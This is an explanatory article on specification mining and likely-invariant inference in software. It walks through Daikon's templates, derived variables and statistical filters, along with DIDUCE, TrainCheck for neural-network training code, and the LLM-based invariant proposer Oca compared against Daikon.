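# Specification Mining and Invariant Inference from Observed Program Behavior

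## Program specifications, execution traces and neural network activations

Specification mining works out what a program must do from its code or, more often, from records of the code running. A specification is a precise statement of required behavior, separate from the code that implements it. Most programs don't have one. Around 2000, software researchers began to build tools that run a program many times, record what happens and generalize from the records. Some produce statements about the values of variables, and others produce diagrams of the order in which operations may occur. Researchers have since tried the same approach on neural networks, whose inner parts have no written description.

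### Conditions on values

David Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming* (1981) contains a short program that adds up an array. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, used it to introduce Daikon, their tool for finding properties of variables. In everyday notation it reads:

```
sum(b, n):
    i = 0
    s = 0
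    while i ≠ n:
        s = s + b[i]
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

Here b is an array of numbers and n is how many of them to add. Gries wrote three formal statements about the program. The precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, is n ≥ 0. The postcondition, which must hold when it ends, is s = b[0] + … + b[n−1]. The loop invariant, which must hold every time execution reaches the test at the top of the loop, is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s is the sum of the elements before position i.

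The loop invariant makes it possible to prove the postcondition without running the program. Hoare gave the rule in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). If a statement is true before the loop, and one pass through the body keeps it true, then it is true after any number of passes, and when the loop stops, the loop's condition must be false. Before the first pass, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds because the sum of no elements is 0. Each pass adds b[i] to s and increases i by one, so s is again the sum of all elements before position i. When the loop stops, i equals n, and substituting n for i turns the invariant into the postcondition.

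Hoare's rule describes only runs that finish. The precondition matters for whether the loop finishes, because if n is −1, i counts up from 0 and never equals n.

Running the procedure gives another kind of information. A program point is a place in the code where a tool records values, such as the entry, the exit or the top of the loop. A trace is the record of one run. To get one, a tool adds statements to the program that write the variables to a file, a step called instrumentation. For b = [4, −1, 6] and n = 3 the file would hold roughly this, with b unchanged throughout:

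| Program point | n | i | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| entry | 3 | not set | not set |
| top of loop | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| top of loop | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| top of loop | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| top of loop | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| exit | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Gries's loop invariant fits all four loop rows. Invariant inference works in reverse, starting from the rows and looking for properties that fit all of them. Strictly, an invariant is a property that holds every time execution reaches a given program point. A property that is only known to fit the recorded rows is a likely invariant, and it may not hold in unrecorded runs.

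### Conditions on order

Many rules about software concern the order of events. For example, a program must open a file before reading from it, and it should close the file afterwards. A state machine with two states, Closed and Open, can express this rule. The machine starts in Closed. The event "open" moves it from Closed to Open, "read" keeps it in Open, and "close" moves it from Open back to Closed. There are no other transitions, so the machine rejects a read while the file is closed. If we add that a run may end only in Closed, the machine also rejects runs that leave the file open. It then accepts the sequence open, read, read, close. It rejects read, open, close at the first event, and it rejects open, read because that run ends in Open.

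A trace here is a list of events, with enough data to distinguish between files, because a program may have several open at once and the rule applies to each separately. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), which introduced specification mining under that name, Ammons, Bodík and Larus studied network sockets, the endpoints through which programs exchange data. Their traces list each function call with its arguments and result. If the call that creates a socket returns 7 and a later call takes 7 as its argument, both calls concern the same socket. The rule they wanted to infer resembles the file rule but has more steps: a server must create a socket, bind it to an address, set it to listen, and accept a connection before it can read from that connection. Inferring a state machine from the traces is a separate learning problem.

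Large systems often already record traces in the form of logs. He, He and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* that logs are often the only data on what a system did while running. In their example, a method that sets a temperature might write a line giving the new value, 61, and the old one, 42. But logs contain only what developers chose to print, so a tool cannot infer a rule about a variable that no line mentions.

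### Why specifications are missing and what they are for

Ernst and his co-authors noted in 2001 the "near absence of explicit invariants" in existing programs. More recent counts are not much higher. Ferreira, Mendes and Ferreira (2024), in *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications*, searched 2,390 open-source Android apps for 248 language constructs that express contracts, meaning preconditions, postconditions and invariants in the code itself. A few apps use contracts heavily, but the majority do not use them significantly. In the Java apps, about 82% of the preconditions were checks that a value is not null. Such checks are useful, but they give a reader almost no idea what a procedure is for.

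Cost is the usual explanation for the lack of formal specifications, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) still identifies it as the main constraint on formal verification. Ammons and colleagues argue that someone will pay to write down a rule like "never follow a null pointer" because it applies to every program in a language. Fewer programs benefit from a rule about one program's own data structures, which applies only to that program, and few people understand such a rule well enough to write it.

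Specifications also go out of date as the code changes, and it is hard to trace them to the code that satisfies them. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems. Developers now write specifications for AI coding agents, and the study found 470,795 such files in 73,030 public repositories, almost all from 2025 or later. These files are typically prose, and Lahiri (2026) objects in *Intent Formalization* that such specifications remain informal, so no tool can mechanically check the code against them. They help an agent write the code, but they do little to relieve the shortage of checkable specifications that specification mining was meant to address.

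Formal specifications help programmers maintain, test and verify programs, and find bugs in them. Maintenance was the original motive for Daikon, because a programmer who can see the assumptions that a procedure depends on is less likely to break them by accident. Hoare had already pointed out that one can safely swap a subroutine for any other that meets the same specification. Testing needs specifications because a test has to compare the result with something. Without a specification, according to *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), automatic techniques can look only for crashes and other general errors, or for regressions from earlier behavior. A verifier, which is a tool that tries to prove a property for all inputs, needs a property to prove. A rule that most runs obey is also a good way to find the code that breaks it.

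### Observed, general and intended behavior

Zeller (2003), in *Program Analysis*, lists questions that programmers ask every day, including what did happen, what can happen and what should happen. A specification miner has direct evidence of what did happen. Its users usually want to know either what can happen or what should happen, and the distinction between those two matters a great deal.

Ernst and colleagues ran the array program on 100 random arrays with between 7 and 13 elements, so n lay between 7 and 13 in every run. This bound holds for the observed runs but not for the program in general, which can also sum an array of three elements. A single array of length 3 would expose the error, but even another thousand arrays from the same generator would not, because their lengths would all fall within the same range.

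Now suppose that a programmer types n − 1 instead of n in the loop's test. Then, for every n of at least 1, s is the sum of all the elements but the last in every possible run. A perfect inference tool would report this property, and a verifier would prove it. The property is true of the program's general behavior, but it is still a bug because it contradicts what the programmer intended.

The server program in *Mining Specifications* has the opposite problem. A return statement in its main loop leaves the procedure without closing the socket. If the condition that triggers it is rare, the recorded runs may all show the correct order of calls. The observed behavior then matches the intended behavior, but the program's general behavior does not. Mining is most useful in this case. A tool infers from the good runs that sockets get closed, and a verifier checks every path through the code against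 that rule and finds the bad one. This approach relies on a maxim from the project's web page, *Specification Mining*: "Common behavior is correct behavior." The maxim is an empirical assumption about programs that have passed some tests, and it fails if a bug occurs in most runs.

Daikon also reported that n equals the length of b, which Gries had left out of his precondition. The code does not need this, since it could also sum the first five elements of a longer array. But Gries's text makes clear that he meant n to be the length, and the test arrays followed this. The property was therefore intended and held in the observed runs, although it does not hold for every possible call. It might also hold for every call that some larger program actually makes. Studies that count inferred properties as right or wrong have to define "all runs" as either all runs of a procedure in isolation or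 all runs within a larger program.

Intention is also the hardest of the three to determine, because it may not be written down anywhere. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which returns [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which returns [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically write code for the first meaning. If the user wanted the second, running that code or proving properties of it won't reveal the mistake, because only the user can say which meaning was intended.

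Static analysis examines a program's text and can cover every run, but it has to simplify the program's state to do so, and its conclusions are often weak. *Static and Dynamic Analysis* (Ernst, 2003) gives the example of a function that returns an absolute value, about which a static tool might establish only that the result is not negative. Dynamic analysis runs the program, so it gets exact values without this simplification, even for a library whose source code is unavailable. However, nothing guarantees that the next run will resemble the recorded ones, so its findings may not hold in general. Neither method can determine what the program's author intended.

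### Precision, recall and false positives

Tools that infer program properties can report incorrect properties and miss correct ones. A false positive is a reported property that held in the recorded runs but does not hold in general, which is how *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) uses the term. Precision is the share of reported properties that are correct. Recall is the share of correct properties that the tool reported.

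Suppose someone lists four correct properties for the exit of the array program: s is the sum of the first n elements, n has not changed, b has not changed, and i equals n. A tool reports the first three, plus "n is between 7 and 13" and "every element is at least −100". Three of its five reports are correct, so its precision is 60%. It found three of the four listed properties, so its recall is 75%.

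Precision and recall both depend on what counts as a correct property. In the program with the n − 1 bug, reporting "s is the sum of all but the last element" raises precision if correct means provable, but lowers it if correct means intended. Recall also depends on who chose the properties to look for. Any true property implies infinitely many weaker ones (if s is the sum, then s is also either the sum or 17), so recall is always measured against a list of properties that someone considered worth finding.

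A property can also be correct but too weak to be very useful. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two arrays. It required that every element in the result occur in both inputs and that no element occur twice in the result. Expert reviewers had labeled it strong, but a procedure that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The fix was to also require that every element found in both inputs appear in the result. Measuring precision would not have revealed this weakness, since both of the original clauses are correct.

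### Neural networks

A neural network is a program in which the code is short and general and almost everything specific to the task sits in a large collection of numbers, the weights. The network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice of function replaces negative totals by zero:

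activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c)

The result is the unit's activation for that input. With weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 2, the inputs 1 and 2 give a total of 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5, which is also the activation. The inputs 1 and 3 give a total of −0.5, and the activation is 0. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible image label. Large language models have billions of weights and some parts that are more complex, but they also compute activations layer by layer. Their output is a probability for each possible next piece of text.

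Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a large model, it repeats these steps many millions of times. Ordinary training measures error at the final output. The people who train an image classifier can say, at least loosely, what the whole network must do, but they don't specify what any individual unit must do, and training doesn't produce such a specification.

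Traces of a neural network are easy to collect. One can treat a layer as a program point, run the network on many inputs and record the activations, which gives a table like the one for the array program but with thousands of columns. As with programs, a property that held in those runs may not hold for all inputs. The idea of intended behavior is harder to apply to networks. When a programmer calls a variable s and uses it for a running sum, one can learn its purpose by asking the programmer or guess it from the name. No programmer gave a purpose to each unit in a trained network, so any claim about what a unit ought to compute has to come from what the whole network ought to do.

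## How Daikon finds likely invariants in variable values

Daikon takes a program and a set of inputs and returns a list of likely invariants for each program point. It generates every property of certain fixed forms that could hold at each point, tests each one against the recorded values, and discards those that fail. The remaining properties go through several filters before a programmer reads them. Ernst and his colleagues built the first version in the late 1990s, and the tool is still available. Its University of Washington home page, *The Daikon invariant detector*, lists support for eight programming languages, including C, C++, C# and Java, as well as for spreadsheets.

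### Recording values

An instrumenter adds the recording statements to a program, and Daikon needs one for each language. The early instrumenters for C, Java and Lisp rewrote the source code. As Ernst and colleagues describe it, the instrumenter parses the program, finds the variables that exist at each program point, and inserts code there to write their values to a file. The usual program points are the entry and exit of every procedure, and the user can add the tops of loops. Exit records also include the parameters' entry values, so Daikon can report how a procedure changes a variable. For example, it can report x = orig(x) + 1, where orig(x) is the value of x on entry.

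The inference step handles only numbers, strings and sequences of numbers, so the instrumenter has to convert everything else. It turns an array of tree nodes, each with a left and a right child, into one array of left children and one of right children. It turns a linked list into the sequence of elements reached by following its links.

C programs need extra care because a pointer to a single number has the same type as a pointer to an array, a running program keeps no record of an array's length, and following an uninitialized pointer can crash the program. The C instrumenter therefore attaches a status record to every variable, with the time of its last assignment and the smallest and largest array index used so far. In the experiments of the 2001 article, instrumentation could slow a program by more than a factor of ten because the program spent most of its time writing to the file.

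### Derived variables and templates

Many useful properties involve quantities that no program variable holds. The postcondition of the array-sum program is that s equals the sum of the array, but no other variable holds that sum. Daikon therefore adds derived variables, expressions it computes from the recorded values and treats like any other variable. From a sequence it derives the length, the first two and last two elements, the sum, the minimum and the maximum. From a sequence b and a number i it derives b[i], b[i−1] and the parts of b that end at those positions. It also counts how often the program has called each function. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) reports a total of 25 kinds of derived variable.

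Daikon could derive variables from derived variables forever, so by default it stops after two rounds. It also derives them in stages, using the invariants it has already found to skip meaningless variables. For example, if i is always at least the length of b, then b[i] is always out of bounds, so Daikon does not create it.

A template is a fixed form of property with gaps for variables, and often for constants that Daikon computes from the data. The main families are these:

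| Variables | Templates |
|---|---|
| One of any kind | has a constant value; takes only a few different values; is never set |
| One number | lies in a range; is never 0; always leaves the same remainder when divided by some number |
| Two numbers | y = ax + c; x < y, x ≤ y, x = y, x ≠ y; y is the absolute value of x; any one-number property of x + y or x − y |
| Three numbers | z = ax + by + c; z is the minimum, product or greatest common divisor of x and y, or another standard function of them |
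| One sequence | is sorted; has elements that are all equal; has elements that all lie in a range |
| Two sequences | one is part of the other; one is the reverse of the other; a linear relation holds element by element |
| A number and a sequence | the number occurs in the sequence |

The 2007 paper lists 75 invariants of this sort, and users can add their own. The developers based the original list on their experience of programming and writing specifications, and changed it only between experiments to avoid tuning it to the programs under test. Daikon cannot report a property outside its list, even when the data strongly support it. The list has no linear relations over four or more variables, and no template for the balance conditions of particular kinds of tree.

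Derived variables greatly extend what the templates can express. For example, Daikon represents "s is the sum of the elements before position i" as an instance of x = y, where y is the derived variable sum(b[0..i−1]).

### Testing the candidates

Daikon generates candidate invariants by filling each template with every variable, pair or triple of variables that fits it. It then checks the candidates against the recorded samples, one sample at a time. A sample is the set of values from one visit to a program point. Daikon discards a candidate as soon as a sample contradicts it.

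The run on b = [4, −1, 6] with n = 3 visits the top of the loop four times. Four of the many candidates would fare as follows:

| Candidate | i = 0, s = 0 | i = 1, s = 4 | i = 2, s = 3 | i = 3, s = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i < n | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| s = a·i + c | fits | sets a = 4, c = 0 | fails, since 4·2 is not 3 | not tested |
| s ≥ i | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| s = sum(b[0..i−1]) | holds | holds | holds | holds |

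Daikon computes the constants in each template from the samples, without theorem proving. For a linear relation between two variables, the first two samples determine the constants, and Daikon checks every later sample against them. A linear relation over three variables needs three samples to determine its constants. In other templates, Daikon adjusts the constants as new samples arrive. It widens a range to include each new value. For remainders, it takes the greatest common divisor of the differences between values. If x takes the values 3, 11, 19 and 31, the differences are 8, 8 and 12, whose greatest common divisor is 4, so x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 in every sample.

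The candidate s ≥ i held in the first run only by chance. A second run on an array that starts with −5 would eliminate it, because after one pass through the loop i is 1 and s is −5.

### Results on the array-sum program

The 100 random arrays that Ernst and colleagues used for the array-sum program had 7 to 13 elements, each between −100 and 100. The runs produced 1,307 records: 100 at the entry, 100 at the exit and 1,107 at the top of the loop. Ernst (2000), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants*, his dissertation, prints the full output. Set against Gries's textbook specification, it looks like this:

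| | Gries | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | n ≥ 0 | n = size(b); n in [7..13]; all elements of b in [−100..100] |
| Postcondition | s is the sum of b[0] to b[n−1] | s = sum(b); i = n; n and b have not changed; the same two ranges |
| Loop invariant | 0 ≤ i ≤ n; s is the sum of the elements before position i | i in [0..13]; i ≤ n; s = sum(b[0..i−1]); n = size(b); the same two ranges |

Daikon recovered everything in the textbook specification, although the precondition n ≥ 0 appears only in the stronger form n in [7..13]. Daikon also found that n = size(b), which Gries had left out, and that the procedure leaves its inputs unchanged, which is useful to callers. The two ranges describe only the random input generator.

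Ernst then repeated the experiment with lengths and elements drawn from exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The program, the number of runs, and the average length and element value stayed the same. This time Daikon reported the precondition n = size(b) and n ≥ 0 and no longer reported ranges for the elements, so its output was almost identical to the textbook specification. The results differed because the statistical filter treats the edges of the two distributions differently.

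Daikon also recovered all the formal specifications in two chapters of Gries's book. This was an easy test because the programs are under 20 lines each, their author derived them from specifications, and the researchers wrote the test suites themselves.

### A stack class and a text-replacement program

The 2007 paper's example is a Java class that implements a stack, a collection in which one adds and removes items at the top. The class stores the items in an array, theArray, and the position of the top item in topOfStack, which is −1 if the stack is empty. Daikon looks for object invariants, which hold whenever no operation on the stack is in progress. It pools the samples from the entries and exits of all the public operations into one artificial program point.

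Daikon reported that topOfStack is at least −1 and at most the array's length minus one, and that every array element above the top is null, Java's value for "no object". A reader can infer from this that the operation for removing an item also clears its slot, which allows Java to reclaim the memory. Daikon also reported that no element up to the top is null. This was true only because the test suite never put null on the stack, although the class allows it. Ernst and colleagues still consider the property worth reporting because it points to a missing test.

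For the isFull operation, Daikon reported that the result is true exactly when topOfStack equals the array's length minus one. Because no single template covers such a conditional property, Daikon splits the samples by a condition, in this case whether the operation returned true or false. It then infers properties for each part and reports the ones that differ. It can also take splitting conditions from the tests in the program's source code.

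A property that Daikon fails to report can also be informative. In a study published in 2001, Ernst and colleagues asked two programmers to extend replace, an uncommented 563-line C program that finds and replaces patterns in text. The programmers assumed that a certain loop always ran at least once, which required one index to be strictly smaller than another. Daikon reported only "smaller or equal", so they looked up the recorded calls in which the two were equal and found an index of 101 or more into an array of 100 elements. Nobody had noticed this bug from the program's 5,542 existing tests. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that the programmers could have found everything they learned in the study by reading the code carefully and adding print statements, but the programmers would probably not have thought to check this. Both were professors of software engineering and colleagues of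 Ernst, so they may not be typical users.

### Filtering out coincidences

A property can hold in every sample just because there were few samples. For each property that held in every sample, Daikon therefore calculates the probability that random data would satisfy it. It reports the property only if this probability is below a limit that the user sets.

Take the property x ≠ 0. Suppose the recorded values of x lie in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but x was never 0. If all r values are equally likely, one sample misses 0 with probability 1 − 1/r, and k independent samples all miss it with probability

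(1 − 1/r)^k

In an example from Ernst, the program reached a program point three times, with x equal to 7, −42 and 22. There are 65 whole numbers from −42 to 22, so three values picked at random from that range would all be nonzero with probability (64/65)³, or about 0.95. This is too likely to happen by chance, so Daikon does not report x ≠ 0. With a limit of 1% on this probability, it would need 298 nonzero samples from the same range before it reported x ≠ 0. The 2001 article used a 1% limit, partly to show what spurious output looks like, and recommended a much smaller one for real use. With a million candidate invariants, a 1% limit could lead Daikon to report up to 10,000 coincidences.

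Daikon uses a different test for ranges. It reports an upper bound if values near the maximum occur about as often as expected from a uniform distribution that ends there, or if the maximum itself occurs far more often than expected, as if larger values had been cut off. The lengths 7 to 13 were all about equally common, so Daikon reported both bounds. The exponential distribution tails off gradually, so Daikon did not report its largest value as a bound. Results near the limit vary by chance. In the run printed in the 2001 article, Daikon reported only the lower bound for the array elements on entry, but it reported both bounds on a second run with arrays from the same generator.

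The formula for x ≠ 0 assumes a uniform distribution. Ernst accepts that values rarely follow one, but argues that only the order of magnitude of the result matters. The assumption that samples are independent caused more trouble in practice. The loop does not change the array b, so each array appears unchanged in about 11 loop samples. In one version of the experiment, Daikon reported at the top of the loop, but not at the entry, that the first element of b is never 0. The recorded first elements lay between −99 and 96, so r was 196. The formula gives about 0.60 for the 100 samples at the entry, far too high to report, and about 0.0035 for the 1,107 samples at the loop, which is below 1%. But both sets of samples contain the same 100 arrays, so the loop provides no extra evidence.

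Ernst's rule counts a sample only if the program has assigned the variable since the last visit to that program point. Using 1,000 tests on a group of C programs, he compared this rule with counting every sample. Counting every sample added 33 properties to a baseline of 5,059, and he judged all 33 irrelevant. It also lost six relevant ones.

The filter can't detect a biased test suite. It compares the data with random data, and the range [7..13] is a real regularity, even though it comes from the generator. More arrays from the same generator would only make the range look better justified. The filter also can't account for rare events. If x is zero for one input in a million, x ≠ 0 will very likely pass the filter after a few thousand runs. Estimating how often a reported property will fail in future requires a different calculation, with assumptions about where future inputs come from.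 Daikon will also suppress a true property at a program point that the tests rarely reach.

### Redundant properties and unrelated variables

Many of the remaining properties follow from others. If x always lies between 7 and 13, there is no point in also reporting that x is not 0. Daikon removes such properties from the output and, where it can, avoids testing them at all. Ernst and colleagues describe four ways in which it does this:

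- If two variables are always equal, Daikon tests properties of only one of them.
- If a variable always had the same value, say 5, then "x is odd" and "x ≥ 5" follow, and Daikon does not test them.
- If every sample at one program point also appears at a second, as with the exit of a public operation and the pooled point for object invariants, then whatever holds at the pooled point also holds at the exit.
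- More generally, Daikon skips a property that some combination of others implies. For example, 0 < x < y and z = 0 together imply that z is the whole-number part of x divided by y.

The 2007 paper reports that these measures reduce the number of properties to check by 99%. In the earlier version, Ernst could not even measure the time saved by skipping redundant work, because without this step Daikon ran out of memory. He counted what happened to the candidates for tcas, an aircraft collision-avoidance program with nine procedures and 136 lines of code:

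| Outcome | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| A sample contradicted it | 5,473,523 |
| It survived, but the statistical filter rejected it | 10,694 |
| It survived, but followed from another survivor | 9,985 |
| Daikon reported it | 3,008 |

Daikon had skipped almost 1.7 million other candidates as redundant or known to be false. Even so, 3,008 properties is more than 300 per procedure, far more than most people would read.

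Some true properties are useless because they relate variables that have nothing to do with each other. For example, if a program stores the temperature in one variable and the number of seconds since 1970 in another, the temperature will always be the smaller number. Daikon can use abstract types to avoid such comparisons. An abstract type is a group of variables whose values interact somewhere in the program, for instance because the code adds them, compares them or assigns one to the other. Two variables declared as integers can belong to different abstract types.

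In the array-sum program, i is comparable to n because the loop compares them, and s is comparable to the elements of b because the loop adds them. With this restriction, Daikon would never test the coincidental candidate s ≥ i. It would also miss that property when it must hold, as it does if every element of b is a positive whole number. Ernst found no such loss in real code. On three C programs, the restriction reduced the average number of other variables each variable could be compared with from 8.8 to 0.6. Daikon reported 45% fewer properties and took 25% less time. The properties it no longer reported for the program replace seemed irrelevant to most programming tasks.

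### How the cost grows

Daikon treats each program point separately, so the total time is proportional to the number of program points. The time at one point depends on the number of variables there and on the number of samples. Ernst and colleagues give a rough formula, which in slightly different notation is

time ≈ P × (V³ × f + T × R)

P is the number of program points, V the number of variables at each, f the short time needed to eliminate a false candidate, T the number of candidates that survive, and R the size of the test suite. V is cubed because a template has at most three variables. At an average program point in replace, Daikon handled 71 variables, 65 of them derived. The 71 variables form 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples, each of which can fill several templates.

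This is manageable because most candidates state a precise relation that the variables don't have, and the first few samples refute it. In tcas, over 99.5% of the candidates that Daikon tested failed on some sample. Daikon has to check only the surviving candidates against the entire trace, so the number of samples is multiplied by T, not by the cube of V.

Measured times match this account fairly well. With 1,000 tests of replace, an average program point had about 10,000 samples and took 220 seconds. With 3,000 tests, it had about 34,000 samples and took 540 seconds. These times come from an unoptimized Python program on a 450 MHz computer, so only their growth is still informative. Doubling the number of variables multiplied the time by about 2.5, and quintupling it multiplied the time by about eight. This is slower than the approximately quadratic growth the article describes, which would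 give factors of 4 and 25.

More tests also bring diminishing returns. For replace, the output changed most between 500 and 1,000 randomly chosen tests and much less after that. Many of the later changes were minor, such as "s1 ≥ 0" becoming "s1 in [0..98]" for an index into an array of length 100. The kind of test mattered more than the number. Random strings are rarely valid search patterns, so they hardly reached the functions that process patterns, and Daikon missed many properties there. Inputs generated from a grammar of valid patterns gave results much closer to those from the hand-written tests.

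By 2007, researchers had applied Daikon to an air-traffic control system with over a million lines of code. For programs of that size, users often have to restrict Daikon to part of the program or turn off some templates and derived variables.

### Checking during the run

Daikon analyzes variable values and then lists likely invariants. *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) describes DIDUCE, a tool that infers properties of a Java program while it runs and warns the user when one of them is violated. DIDUCE starts with the strictest possible assumption, that an expression always has its first observed value. When a different value appears, it issues a warning, relaxes the assumption just enough to allow the new value, and lets the program continue. In a training phase, it relaxes the assumptions without issuing warnings.

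To make this fast, DIDUCE has only one template. For each expression, it stores the first value and a record of which binary digits have never changed. If a variable is first 0 and then 1, only the last digit has changed. If the variable later becomes 2 (binary 10), the second-to-last digit changes for the first time and DIDUCE issues a warning. After that, it accepts 0, 1, 2 and also 3, which has never occurred.

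DIDUCE ranks warnings by confidence, which is the number of times the program has evaluated the expression divided by the number of values the property allows. A large drop in confidence means something new happened after a long period of regular behavior.

The example with 0, 1 and 2 comes from a real bug. Hangal and Lam tested DIDUCE on a simulator of a computer's memory system that engineers were already using for design decisions. A status variable was nearly always 0 or 1 at a certain line, and the code did not handle the rare value 2 correctly. That value first occurred after almost an hour of normal running time. DIDUCE reported it with the largest drop in confidence of the run, and the programmer recognized the mistake immediately. The run produced 710 warnings about changed values, 40 of them with a large drop in confidence. Among so many, no one noticed an early warning that the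 simulated clock had moved backwards, which was also due to a bug. Programs ran 6 to 20 times slower under DIDUCE, even with the simulator split across ten machines.

### Checking the code that trains neural networks

Training code for neural networks is a good candidate for this kind of checking because it can go wrong without crashing. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. The model is too large for one GPU, so the training code splits most layers across several GPUs. It keeps a full copy of some small layers on each GPU, and these copies must stay identical. The bug limited the size of the weight updates for these layers on the first GPU only, and the copies drifted apart. The error measure that developers watch during training looked normal, and they did not discover the problem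 for 10 days.

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to infer and check properties of training code. They argue that Daikon's templates, which relate individual variables, are too low-level for errors in this code. TrainCheck's templates include "these two values are always equal", "this function call always contains that event" and "these functions always run in this order". The templates apply to types of variable rather than individual variables, which reduces the number of candidates. In a small test model, 104 weight variables would have formed 5,356 pairs, but nearly all the variables have the same type.

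TrainCheck differs from Daikon most in how it handles a candidate that fails. "Two sets of weights are equal" is false for most pairs in a model, so Daikon's rule would discard it almost at once. TrainCheck collects the passing and failing cases and looks for a precondition that is true in every passing case and false in every failing one. For the BLOOM error, it starts with the conditions that all the passing cases share: the weights are not split, they are on different GPUs of the same group, and they are stored in GPU memory. The weights in the failing cases are also stored in GPU memory, so TrainCheck drops that condition and keeps the others. If it finds no suitable precondition, it discards the candidate.

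This replaces the statistical filter. In the BLOOM example, the equality held once for every 38 times it failed, so a filter based on frequency could easily have removed the property that exposes the bug. TrainCheck inferred it from a run on two GPUs, although the original training used 384. Many training programs use the same libraries, so properties can also carry over from one program to another. Developers can therefore infer properties from well-tested example programs and check them on a new one.

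Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within a single training step. Existing methods caught two, according to University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). The researchers had chosen the templates after studying such errors, so the tool may do less well on unfamiliar kinds. But it also found six previously unknown bugs in widely used training libraries, whose developers confirmed all six. TrainCheck targets incorrect code and isn't meant to catch poor design choices, such as an unsuitable training objective. Its properties describe the process that produces the weights, not what the trained network computes.

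## Language models as proposers of candidate invariants

Daikon can report only properties that fit its templates. A language model that has the source code in its prompt can propose any property the programming language can express, and the test runs then serve only to eliminate false proposals. In October 2026 Arvan and colleagues described Oca, a tool for Java programs that works this way, and compared it with Daikon. Ernst worked on both tools.

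Their running example is a method from Spring, a widely used Java framework. It converts a collection into a single value of another type. In everyday notation it reads:

```
convert(source, sourceType, targetType):
    if source is null:
        return null
    if sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType):
        return source
    if source is empty:
        return null
    return the first element of source, converted to targetType
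```

Oca reported this property at the method's exit:

```
!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source
```

The exclamation mark means "not" and the two bars mean "or", so the formula means that if the source already has an acceptable type, the method returns it unchanged. Daikon reported only that the method leaves its object's conversionService field unmodified, which is true but doesn't explain what the method is for. Daikon has no template that calls isAssignableTo, because that method belongs to Spring.

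### From prompt to surviving candidates

Oca sends the model one prompt for each method entry and exit, asking for up to five candidate invariants, each a boolean Java expression. The prompt contains the method body, the variables available at that point, and one or two worked examples. It also includes the surrounding class's documentation and fields, and the signatures and comments of its other methods.

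Arvan and colleagues chose this prompt by trying six prompting styles and then six kinds of context on six large Java projects, and counting the candidates that survived the tests. Adding worked examples raised the total from 17,643 to 19,273, and adding the class description raised it to 20,518. A trivial property counts as much as an important one in these totals, so they also read the output for ten methods. Only the prompts with class context produced the key property of `convert`.

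Many candidates are unusable, and Oca removes the obvious ones before running anything. It rejects expressions that are true by their form alone, such as "A or not A", and expressions that mention a variable that does not exist at the method's entry. It also rejects constructs that often change the program's state, such as creating an object. It then inserts the remaining candidates into the source code and compiles it. If the compiler reports an error inside a candidate, Oca deletes that candidate and compiles again.

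Finally, Oca runs the project's existing test suite, and the program evaluates each candidate expression whenever execution reaches its program point. One false result or one exception eliminates the candidate. Oca cannot work from a recorded trace as Daikon does, because a trace contains no live objects on which to call methods such as isAssignableTo. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loop in which a verifier, not a test suite, rejects the model's guesses.

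Oca reports a candidate that held even if the tests evaluated it only once. It has no counterpart to Daikon's statistical filter or abstract types because it tests so few candidates. The model proposes at most five per program point, after processing the code, so coincidences are much rarer than in Daikon.

### Candidates that disturb the program

Oca's candidates are pieces of code, so unlike Daikon's templates, which only compare recorded values, they can change the state of the running program. For example, a candidate might check whether a queue has a next item by removing that item, and every later observation may then be wrong.

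Some tools try to prove that an expression has no such side effects, but they are so conservative that they would reject many useful candidates. Oca uses the tests instead. If a test fails only after Oca inserts the candidates, Oca reruns it with ever smaller sets of them until removing any one more would make the failure disappear. It then disables the candidates in that set and reruns the test to confirm that it passes. Oca cannot detect a side effect that doesn't make any test fail.

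Candidates can also trigger one another. For example, a candidate at convert's exit might call the conversion service again and check that the answer is not null. That call may run a different converter, whose own candidates could fail on inputs that exist only because of the check, even though they hold in every real run. Two methods that call each other could also keep triggering checks forever. Oca therefore allows only one check at a time on each thread (a sequence of instructions that runs independently of others). If a running check leads to another candidate, the program skips that candidate.

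Some candidates still never finish, for instance because they call a method that waits for input. Oca stops a run that prints nothing for too long or exceeds its time limit. It then disables the candidate that was running and starts again with twice the time, up to a maximum.

### Oca and Daikon compared

Arvan and colleagues ran both tools on the six projects and on five more from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that supplies a faulty and a corrected version of the code for each bug. On average across the 11 projects, 28% of Oca's surviving properties called a method of the project itself and 5% related more than three variables. Daikon's templates allow neither. The other results were:

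| | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| False positives in a sample of 50 properties | 9 (18%) | 38 (76%) |
| Bugs exposed, out of 25 | 9 | 4 |
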